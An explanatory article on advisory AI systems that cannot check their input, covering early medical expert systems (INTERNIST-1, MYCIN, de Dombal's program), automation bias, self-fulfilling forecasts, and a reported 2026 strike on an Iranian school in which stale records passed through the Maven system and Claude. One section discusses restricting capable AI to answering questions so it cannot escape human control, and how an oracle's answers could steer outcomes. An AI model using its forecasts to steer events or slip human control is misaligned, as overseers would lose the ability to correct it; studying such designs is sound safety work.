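# Advisory AI systems: advice from a system that cannot check its data or see how its advice is carried out

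## What an advisory system is and what it cannot see

An advisory system, or adviser, is a computer system that outputs a recommendation, score, warning or forecast and leaves the action to a person. That person may be a doctor, an officer or a member of the public, and may ignore the advice. Examples include a hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of kidney failure, a cockpit warning to climb, and a credit score that a bank employee reads before deciding on a loan. Researchers began building such systems for medical diagnosis in the late 1950s. Many of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied if-then rules that programmers had drawn from specialists, were also advisers. Newer systems mostly learn their rules from past cases.

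Having a system advise rather than act is often cautious, but it makes the system depend on people for both its input and the execution of its advice. The input is whatever the system receives about the case, whether typed in, measured or read from a database. The execution, often handled by a different person, is what people do once the advice arrives. They may follow only part of it or do nothing. The system can therefore calculate correctly and still contribute to a bad result.

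### From the world to the result

Health informatics has a standard way of describing this dependence, called the "information value chain". Coiera's *Assessing Technology Success and Failure* traces the chain from a user's interaction with a system to a real-world outcome, and attaches probabilities and values to the stages in between. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, apply it to intensive care, where it runs from data to information, decision, action and outcome. For an adviser that cannot check its data, the chain needs one more link at the start, where someone looks, measures or types to produce the data.

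| Stage | Example | What reaches the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| World | A patient has a fever | Nothing directly |
| Recorded data | A nurse types the temperature into the record | Whatever the installers connected |
| Advice | The system reports a 50% risk of infection | Its own output |
| Decision | A doctor orders a blood test and holds back antibiotics | Usually nothing, unless the order passes through the same record |
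| Action | The ward draws the blood four hours later | At best a time stamp |
| Result | The patient recovers or gets worse | Sometimes a later entry in the record |

An advisory system has reliable access only to the recorded data and its own advice. Information about what happens after it gives advice may never reach it, and any that does arrives as more recorded data, with the same weaknesses as the original entry. For example, a prescription in the database does not prove that the patient took the pill.

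Losses compound at each stage between advice and benefit. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review of shared patient records, notes that moving from one stage to the next is never guaranteed and varies with the setting. Suppose a doctor reads the advice in 80% of cases, changes the plan in 80% of those, the ward carries out the new plan in 80% of those, and the treatment then works in 80%. The patient benefits in 41% of cases, and most of the loss would remain even if the adviser were more accurate.

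Vinnakota and colleagues describe two hypothetical patients for whom an accurate prediction may not help. In the first case, a system predicts that an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The patient looks well when a doctor examines them, and the ward already takes vital signs every hour. Nothing in the patient's condition justifies more breathing support yet, so even a near-perfect forecast gives the team nothing to do. In the second case, the team learns something new from the alert and increases breathing support early. The patient may still do badly, because how much to increase support, when to reassess and when to go further depend on the habits of the clinician and the hospital. Vinnakota and colleagues suggest software that adjusts the treatment directly, within limits the clinician sets, which would make it more than an advisory system.

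### Three meanings of "cannot verify"

The complaint that a system "cannot verify its data" runs together three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes the system cannot observe what it is advising on. A program on a standalone computer that receives ten typed findings cannot examine the patient, however well it is programmed, so only a person or an instrument can check those findings against the patient.

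In other cases, the system could check its data but has not been set up to do so. A hospital's laboratory database may hold the test result, but the installers never connected the advisory system to it, or connected it but never set the system to compare the result it was given with the one in the database. This limit results from an organisation's decision, which the organisation can reverse and can reasonably be held responsible for.

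Some systems can test data only against other data. Software can reject a body temperature of 389 degrees, or a discharge date that precedes the admission. Such checks catch entries that clash but miss false entries that fit with the rest, because they never compare an entry with the person or thing it describes. If a clerk opens the wrong patient's file, its entries will all agree because they describe the same real person. An address that was right five years ago still has the proper format. Two databases may match because one was copied from the other, in which case the copy adds no evidence.

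### One wrong entry in ten

A small calculation shows how much can go wrong without any visible fault. Suppose that 10% of the patients at a clinic have a certain disease; this is the prior probability. A finding, say a particular sound in the chest, occurs in 90% of patients with the disease, which is its sensitivity, and in 10% of patients without it, which is its false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of them have the finding. The other 900 are well, and 90 of them have it too. So when a doctor enters the finding as present, the adviser applies Bayes' rule and reports 50%:

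P(disease | finding) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

This figure is also the finding's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true.

Now suppose that whoever fills in the form gets one entry in ten the wrong way round, at random. Among the ill, the form shows the finding for 81 of the 90 who have it and for 1 of the 10 who do not, which makes 82. Among the well, it shows the finding for 81 of the 90 who have it and for 81 of the 810 who do not, which makes 162. The true probability of disease, given an entry of "present", is 82 out of 244:

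P(disease | entry) = (0.82 × 0.1) / (0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.9) ≈ 0.34

Most of the damage comes from the healthy patients because there are so many of them. The adviser keeps reporting 50% because a flipped entry looks the same as a correct one, the arithmetic is valid, and no rule has failed. It also understates the risk when the entry is "absent", reporting 1.2% when the true risk is 2.4%.

The system could not identify the problem from its records alone, even over many patients. It would find the chest sound in 24.4% of records instead of the expected 18%, but accurate records from a clinic where 18% of patients have the disease would produce the same rate. If the system raised its prior to 18% to match, it would report a 66% chance of disease, and this correction would make its estimate less accurate. To tell whether the records are wrong or the disease is more common, someone has to re-examine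 a sample of patients or find out who turned out to be ill.

The example assumes that the 90% and 10% come from a careful study with no flipped entries. If the developers had estimated them from this clinic's own faulty forms, they would have obtained 82% and 18%, and the adviser would correctly report 34%. Random errors do this particular harm when the records in use are less accurate than the records used to estimate the figures, and nobody can tell from a single record whether that is so.

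*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the doubt into the system, which would store most of its input as "source S asserted X" and treat X itself as a separate, unobserved fact with its own probability. At the clinic, an entry would mean only that somebody recorded the chest sound. Given the one-in-ten error rate, the system would arrive at 34%. It would still need a source for that rate, most likely a person who checks a batch of forms against the patients.

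### What people do with advice

Adherence is how often, or how closely, people follow the advice. No single level is always right, because low adherence wastes good advice and high adherence passes on the effect of every flipped entry. Adherence can be very low in hospitals. Vinnakota and colleagues note that clinicians often override or ignore 70–80% of alerts, which researchers interpret as a sign that the alerts give clinicians little they can act on.

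Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what the machine fails to flag, despite other available evidence. Experimenters have measured it by showing doctors wrong suggestions. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, list it with fatigue and lack of courage among the human failures that can make a human check on a machine fail. They expect the risk to be greatest where the person can only approve or stop what the machine proposes.

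Advice can also change the event it describes. A self-defeating forecast prompts action that prevents the predicted event. For example, a doctor reads that a patient's kidneys are likely to fail and stops a harmful drug, and the kidneys recover. A self-fulfilling forecast prompts action that brings the predicted event about. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has a scarce machine for adding oxygen to the blood outside the body, and withholds it from anyone with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance, so the patient does not get the machine and dies. When developers retrain the model on such deaths, its estimate for the next patient of this kind falls to zero. Both effects distort later measurements of the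 forecasts' accuracy.

### Is a system that only answers safer than one that acts?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed restraining systems far more capable than a hospital risk score by limiting them to giving advice. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper concludes that an Oracle AI might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI, but remains potentially dangerous.

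Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a fuller case for the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with total paralysis may be intelligent and goal-directed but still have no affordances. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would deal with most of that risk. Their proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. Its only output is a probability, and its developers train it on a fixed body of data, with no reward for anything that happens in the world afterwards. If training were perfect, each question would have one correct answer, so the system could not choose an answer for the effect it would have.

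The person who receives a system's advice can refuse it, and may know something that the input left out. How much this protects anyone depends on whether that person has independent information and enough time to use it. If a hospital follows a score every time, the score works almost like a treatment order.

Bengio and colleagues accept that an oracle's answers reach the world through the decisions of its users. They also see a difficulty that remains even if the system does nothing but predict, since several different forecasts may each come true once somebody announces them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, illustrates it with a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 10%, money and effort dry up and 10% proves right; if it announces 90%, both pour in and 90% proves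 right. In symbols, a forecast p of event B, given circumstances A, is self-consistent when

P(B | A, answer = p) = p

and here more than one value of p qualifies. To choose between them is to make a decision about the founder's company.

The 2025 proposal was to ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. Heitzig objects that the founder does read the answer, so a forecast for a world in which she never learns it describes the wrong world. The 2026 version from Bengio and colleagues has separate software choose among the self-consistent answers, using explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities under a rule set in advance. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption, this set is the range between the probability that would hold if the oracle declined to answer and the self-fulfilling value that repeated questioning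 would settle on. The rule removes the oracle's choice but not its influence, which Heitzig intends because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what they learn.

None of these repairs helps when the forecast is accurate but the people using it draw the wrong conclusion. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats the patients who gain least and turns away those who would gain most. The model had no aims and made no error, but it was built to predict who would live longest, and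 the centre needed to know whom the treatment would help.

Bengio and colleagues limit the formal safety argument to dangers from misalignment within the predictor itself, so it does not cover such cases. They exclude mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) concludes that such a predictor therefore needs independent verification and operational controls.

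Such verification is easier to arrange than it used to be. Language models in 2026 can query databases and question the user before they answer, so when one accepts a false entry without checking it, the cause is often how somebody deployed it. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner, which may present one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the whole trip with the driver, starting with where and when to travel. A driver who knows that a bridge is closed can reject the single route but cannot explain why. If they plan the trip together, the driver can tell the system about the closure, though the driver can report only what they believe to be true.

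The argument for systems that only answer questions depends on keeping their range of actions small. Wider access can weaken that argument, depending largely on the kind of access. Looking up an existing laboratory result changes nothing on the ward, but ordering a repeat test means drawing blood from a patient and using a technician's time. A hospital can let the system look up results and leave ordering tests to a doctor.

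## INTERNIST-1, an expert system that depended on what the doctor typed in

INTERNIST-1 was a program for diagnosing illness across internal medicine, and its only information about a patient was what the doctor typed in. Jack Myers, a physician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began the project at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, and Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. Their first version reasoned from the causes of disease. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that they abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case. The next version compared the patient with stored descriptions of diseases and added up points.

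### Profiles and points

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program that held a profile of each of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed the findings that doctors had reported in patients with the disease. A finding could be a symptom, a physical sign, a laboratory result or a fact such as the patient's age. The program's vocabulary had about 3,550 findings in 1982 and eventually about 5,000, and users had to describe the patient in exactly those terms.

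The scoring used three numbers. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease. A 0 means the finding is too common to help, and a 5 means it occurs only in that disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Evoking strength corresponds roughly to positive predictive value, and frequency to sensitivity. Import, also from 1 to 5, is how important it is to explain a finding, whatever disease the patient has. The team stressed that the numbers represented judgements, because the medical literature seldom contained real statistics.

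For each disease under consideration, the program converted the numbers into points:

| Value | Evoking strength, if the patient has a finding on the profile | Frequency, if the patient lacks a finding on the profile | Import, if the patient has a finding that is not on the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
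| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A disease also earned a bonus if it was linked to one that the program had already diagnosed. The program then compared the top-scoring disease with its rivals, meaning diseases that accounted for much the same findings. If the leader had no rivals or was at least 90 points ahead, the program diagnosed it. If the nearest rival was 46 to 89 points behind, the program asked the user questions that might confirm the leader. If rivals were closer than that, it asked questions that might rule some out or separate them. After each diagnosis, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and repeated the process on the rest until no finding with an import above 2 remained.

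### One patient, scored twice

Suppose a 45-year-old man has alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking. The paper prints the whole profile for this disease, so anyone can work out his score. The right-hand column shows what happens if he denies that he drinks and the doctor believes him.

| Finding | True entries | One false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Age 26 to 55 | +1 | +1 |
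| Male | +1 | +1 |
| Chronic alcoholism | +10 | −15 |
| Jaundice | +4 | +4 |
| Moderately enlarged liver | +4 | +4 |
| Spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin | +10 | +10 |
| Liver enzyme SGOT between 120 and 400 | +10 | +10 |
| No fever | −15 | −15 |
| Total | 25 | 0 |

Alcoholism has an evoking strength of 2 and a frequency of 4 for this disease, so a false "no" loses the 10 points and adds a 15-point penalty. If the doctor had answered "not available", the score would have been 15. So a doctor who doubted the patient's word would have done better to give that answer.

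INTERNIST-1 decided on a diagnosis by its lead over its rivals, and the denial reduces that lead by more than it reduces the score of alcoholic hepatitis. Suppose a second liver disease explains everything except the drinking, and alcoholism has an import of 3. With true entries, the rival loses 10 points for failing to explain the alcoholism. The denial restores those points, so the lead shrinks by 35 in all. A lead of 60 points becomes 25, and the program switches from trying to confirm alcoholic hepatitis to trying to tell the two diseases apart. Its further questions may still lead to the right diagnosis, for example if a liver biopsy shows the typical changes.

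A false "yes" could do more harm. The team set the winning margin at 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points awarded for a finding that occurs in only one disease. But a rival disease that could not explain the finding also lost points for the finding's import. If two diseases were tied and the finding had an import of 3 or more, a single mistaken entry, such as a biopsy result from another patient's file, was enough to decide the diagnosis. The program could not withdraw a diagnosis when contrary evidence arrived later.

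### What import could do about a false finding

The doctor could answer a question with "yes", "no" or "not available", but could not enter "probably". Of the three numbers, only import made any allowance for spurious findings. An import of 3 meant that the finding might be an unreliable sign of any specific disease. An import of 4 meant that a user could only rarely disregard the finding, for instance as a false positive.

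The team fixed this number in advance for each finding, so it could not reflect how a doctor had obtained a particular result. An experienced physician who clearly feels an enlarged liver in a thin patient makes the same entry as a student who guesses at one in an obese patient, and the program gives both entries the same import. For the patient, it matters how likely the particular observation is to be wrong, and only someone at the bedside could judge that.

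Import also affected only the penalty for diseases that failed to explain a finding. It did not reduce the credit for diseases that did explain it, so a doubtful finding with an evoking strength of 4 still added the full 40 points to a disease's score. If a false finding had an import of 3 or more, it stayed on the list after the program had identified the real disease, and the program then looked for a second disease that the patient did not have.

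Two other features offered some protection. The program stored about 6,500 relationships between findings, such as the fact that a patient with infrequent periods must be female, but these let it check entries only against each other. The team also included a warning that a urine test for urobilinogen, a product of bile, may be unreliable when the kidneys are failing. Before asking for the result, the program asked about a blood test of kidney function. This came closer to judging the evidence in the individual patient, but it worked only for a source of error the team had foreseen and relied on another typed answer.

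Accurate entries could still skew INTERNIST-1's scoring when they overlapped. For example, a patient with too much of one form of bilirubin, a bile pigment, in the blood usually has it in the urine as well. INTERNIST-1 awarded points for both results, although the second added little information. Miller and colleagues found that this double counting gave too much weight to the most common explanation for a set of findings.

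### Appendicitis and Crohn's disease

Even when the doctor made no mistake, the vocabulary could lose the most important fact about a case. Miller gives the example of two patients. One has appendicitis, with pain that begins around the navel and moves to the lower right of the abdomen some hours later, followed by a fever. The other has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, with longstanding pain in the lower right and fever, and only later pain around the navel. A physician could tell them apart by the order and pace of events.

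INTERNIST-1 had no way to represent time, so the user entered all findings as a single list. Two such lists were identical except that one contained "abdomen pain acute" and the other "abdomen pain chronic". Every entry was accurate, so checking the entries would not have helped. The program needed richer input and richer disease profiles to compare it with.

Pople began work on a successor, CADUCEUS, that would handle time, anatomy and severity. Myers grew frustrated with the labour involved, because published studies rarely described the course of an illness consistently. He said he had already spent ten years on the existing profiles and did not have another hundred left in him.

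### How well it did on printed cases

For the 1982 evaluation, the team used case records from the Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base. These 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses, which the team compared with the opinions of the hospital's clinicians and of the expert who had discussed each case in the journal.

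| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program did almost as well as the hospital's doctors on these hard cases. The selection of cases helped, because the program could not diagnose a disease it had no profile for, and the team estimated that its profiles covered only 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Its most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed low potassium in the blood to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help to bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for use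 on patients.

The evaluation tested the program's reasoning on unusually good input. Doctors had already examined these patients and published the cases, and project members then translated the findings into the program's vocabulary. A tired junior doctor who did not know the vocabulary and was unsure of half the findings would have entered much poorer input.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

A consultation typically took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in and wait while the program worked through it on a shared computer at Stanford that few people could access. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that the ambition of such early designs had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. Under the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor hands over a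 complete description of the case and waits for an answer. The Pittsburgh group came to see this as a poor fit for medical practice, because few doctors lose all their diagnostic skill when they meet a difficult case.

Their alternative was Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which kept the disease profiles but ran on a personal computer as a set of tools. A doctor could look up the findings of a disease, or ask which diseases resemble gout. A doctor who entered fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count got a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis and see which findings supported it, which expected findings were missing, and what to examine next. Most of this took seconds or a few minutes.

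QMR still had no access to the patient, but it let doctors more easily use what they knew about the evidence. A doctor who doubted the murmur could leave it out and see whether the list of diagnoses changed. Doing the same with INTERNIST-1 would have taken another long session.

Using the program well took skill, however. At meetings of the American College of Physicians, the team found that capable doctors expected functions QMR lacked and overlooked those it had. To become productive users, they needed individual instruction while they worked on problems of their own; an hour's lecture was not enough. A company began selling QMR in the early 1990s, and Miller suspects that sales eventually faltered because buyers did not get this training.

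Doctors also still had to type in patient data, because few hospitals and practices had suitable electronic records. A doctor who wanted advice from two programs had to enter the same patient's data twice, in two vocabularies. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker thought that perhaps the greatest obstacle to such programs was the lack of patient data that software could read, along with the difficulty of fitting the programs into a doctor's working day.

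### MYCIN and its questions

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the early 1970s, had a much narrower task. It used about 600 if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It worked backwards from possible conclusions and asked the user for the facts its rules required. The user could ask for the reason for a question, which gave a doctor some idea of how much depended on the answer.

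MYCIN represented uncertainty with certainty factors, numbers from −1 for "false" to +1 for "true". Under one rule, if a seriously burned patient's blood culture grew rod-shaped bacteria that were negative on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory test, there was evidence of strength 0.4 that the bacteria belonged to the genus *Pseudomonas*. Two positive factors x and y for the same conclusion combined as x + y − xy, so 0.8 and 0.5 gave 0.9. Unlike INTERNIST-1, MYCIN also let users attach a certainty factor to their own answers, but it accepted both the answer and the factor without checking them.

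Eight infectious-disease specialists judged prescriptions for ten patients without knowing which were MYCIN's. For each patient they saw ten prescriptions, one each from MYCIN, the doctor who had treated the patient, seven other physicians and a medical student. They gave MYCIN's prescriptions an acceptability rating of 65%, and those of five faculty members between 42.5% and 62.5%. The result is impressive, but it also shows how much the specialists disagreed. MYCIN's task also left more room for error than general diagnosis. As Szolovits and Pauker point out, leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far riskier than treating it, so MYCIN could recommend treatment for two suspected infections without deciding between them.

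No hospital put MYCIN into routine use. The main problem was that MYCIN was not connected to other hospital systems and the user had to type in every relevant fact. Some observers also asked who would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

### The abdominal pain program and its form

F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program for a still smaller problem, sudden abdominal pain, where seven diagnoses covered more than 95% of patients. The doctor recorded the symptoms and signs on a printed form. The program compared them with data from earlier patients and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each diagnosis. The developers likened the program to a stethoscope, which provides evidence that a doctor is free to disregard.

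The first trial, published in 1972, followed 304 patients through a surgical unit in Leeds. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The registrars, the middle-ranking doctors whose own observations went into the computer, were right in 77.0%, so the program diagnosed more accurately from their observations than they did. In two cases it produced no diagnosis because the doctors could not agree on the patient's findings, and the researchers counted both as failures of the system.

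The surgical team did not see the program's output during that trial, so the trial tested the calculation but not the effect of the advice. In the next stage of the work, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4% during their trial. After the trial closed in August 1972, the share rose back towards its old level. They suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of communicating with a computer.

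Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tried to separate these influences in a much larger trial, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*. It covered 16,737 patients at eight centres and compared a period before the system arrived with a period after. The first doctor to see the patient diagnosed correctly in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

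At four of the centres, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups with different kinds of help. Initial accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and computer. Where doctors also received feedback on their performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%. The form alone therefore accounted for 11 of the 19 points gained with the form and computer, and at most half of the gain when feedback was added. The researchers' statistical analysis also found that forms and computers contributed about equally.

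The form helped when doctors were collecting data, before there was any advice to follow. It prompted them for details they might otherwise have left out, as patients often leave out details when they describe their symptoms to a chatbot. It may also have made doctors commit to a diagnosis. The share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded no diagnosis, which the researchers counted as an error, fell from 14% to 2%.

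In a before-and-after comparison, improvements with other causes can be mistaken for effects of the system, and doctors may work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Adams and colleagues replied that the staggered design at the four centres corrected for this. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, was not persuaded. He reviewed the trials of such programs and found poor design and selective reporting. He attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback, and recommended that future work focus on those rather than on the computer.

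The program's accuracy gives his argument some support. In the 1986 trial it was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, down from 91.8% in 1972, though they often didn't run the obvious ones. The 1986 trial also relied on more junior doctors than the first, so weaker input may explain part of the decline, but the patients and hospitals differed too. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48–59% of them, an amended version in 56–62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton still goes too far in dismissing the computer, because doctors who used the form and the computer in 1986 did better than those who used only the form. A program that is less accurate than a doctor overall can still help if it prompts the doctor to reconsider a wrong diagnosis.

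Getting this benefit took time that busy doctors did not always have. In the 1986 trial, doctors completed the form for 77% of patients, and a research assistant often operated the computer for them. Outside the trial, the system was hard to sustain. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced it in 1987, and five had stopped using it in routine care within 12 months.

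## The Minab school strike and a targeting system fed outdated records

A doctor who used INTERNIST-1 had usually just examined the patient, but the officers who planned the US attack on Iran in February 2026 could not visit the buildings described in their records. Other agencies had made those records years earlier, and one listed a primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran, as a military facility.

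On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. The teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children early, according to the Associated Press in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in September, says the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century. The Pentagon has investigated but has not released its report. Most of what is public about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and the report could still correct their accounts.

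Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 victims by name, 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults, and puts the full toll between 157 and 168. United Nations investigators cite the Minab prosecutor's April figures of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai in *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. Iranian state media have reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Associated Press gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, so the number's meaning may have changed between reports.

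### How the record went out of date

The school building was once part of the neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, as Straight Arrow News reports in *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. The school also had a website and posted on social media, according to a Reuters investigation that Military Times cites in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

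In 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and typed a remark into a digital tool. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, says the remark had no effect because the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, and nobody passed the information to commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

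The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. If so, the age of the images does not fully explain the mistake. By 2019 the wall had stood for at least two years and the football pitch for at least one, so even the old images should have shown them. Somebody needed to check the label against the images and correct it.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for MIDB and for a more automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. In 2020 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, after the strike, but still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

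MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. A planner who checks a target against the no-strike list may therefore be comparing two entries in the same neglected database. Wes Bryant, who began working at a Pentagon civilian-protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, and its work on updating the list stopped.

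The military had faced this problem before. In the mid-2010s, some of its target data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff set out to update several thousand targets there, and the critical information took more than a year. Before the Iran war, analysts did not finish updating their target records. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarises an earlier CNN report, they started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites for later. This order makes sense for tracking weapons, because missile launchers move and buildings do not, but it can leave records out of date when a building's occupants change.

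The US government thus had the information it needed, which was also publicly available on the school's website. This was a case where the system could have checked its data, but nobody had set it up to do so.

### The Maven Smart System and Claude

The Maven Smart System, made by the American data-analytics company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Its AI helps staff sort and rank possible targets, and military users also coordinate operations through it. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg. By that description, its targeting function is advisory, though doctors and loan officers don't have to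 handle advice at such a pace. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how they fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times reported that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Accounts of how much it contributed are hard to reconcile. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, attributes hundreds of sets of coordinates to Maven as a whole.

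Less is known about Claude's part in choosing this target. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the Minab site entered Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. According to The New York Times in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the Defense Intelligence Agency had already mislabelled the building as a military target when it passed the data to US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war.

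No published account establishes whether Claude ranked the site, whether the site would have made the list without AI, or how closely a person examined the recommendation. Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. Its use in this strike is therefore weak evidence about what it contributed. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it.

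It would also help to know whether Maven's 150 inputs included the tool that held the 2019 remark. If so, the software had access to evidence against the classification and either failed to detect it or had not been instructed to look for it. Otherwise, even a very capable model would have had to find the contradiction in images or on the open web, and nobody has reported that it was given that task.

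### Who expected whom to check

Several people and organisations could have caught the error, but each had some reason to think that checking was someone else's job or had already been done.

| Party | Reported action or position |
|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | Recorded the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Passed on the building with a military label |
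| Central Command staff | In some cases, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence |
| Palantir | Says it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding faults in it |
| Senior commanders | Bypassed warnings that target records were out of date |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | Did not review the site, after cuts from ten people to one |

Bloomberg's sources could not explain why staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that military users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract. A contract can assign responsibility for the data, as European law does for some civilian uses of AI, but an officer cannot learn from the contract what the software has checked.

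That officer would have seen no warning whether Maven had compared every record with recent images and found nothing wrong or had made no comparison at all. Staff who believed Maven had checked the records when it had not would have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound, which is a form of automation bias.

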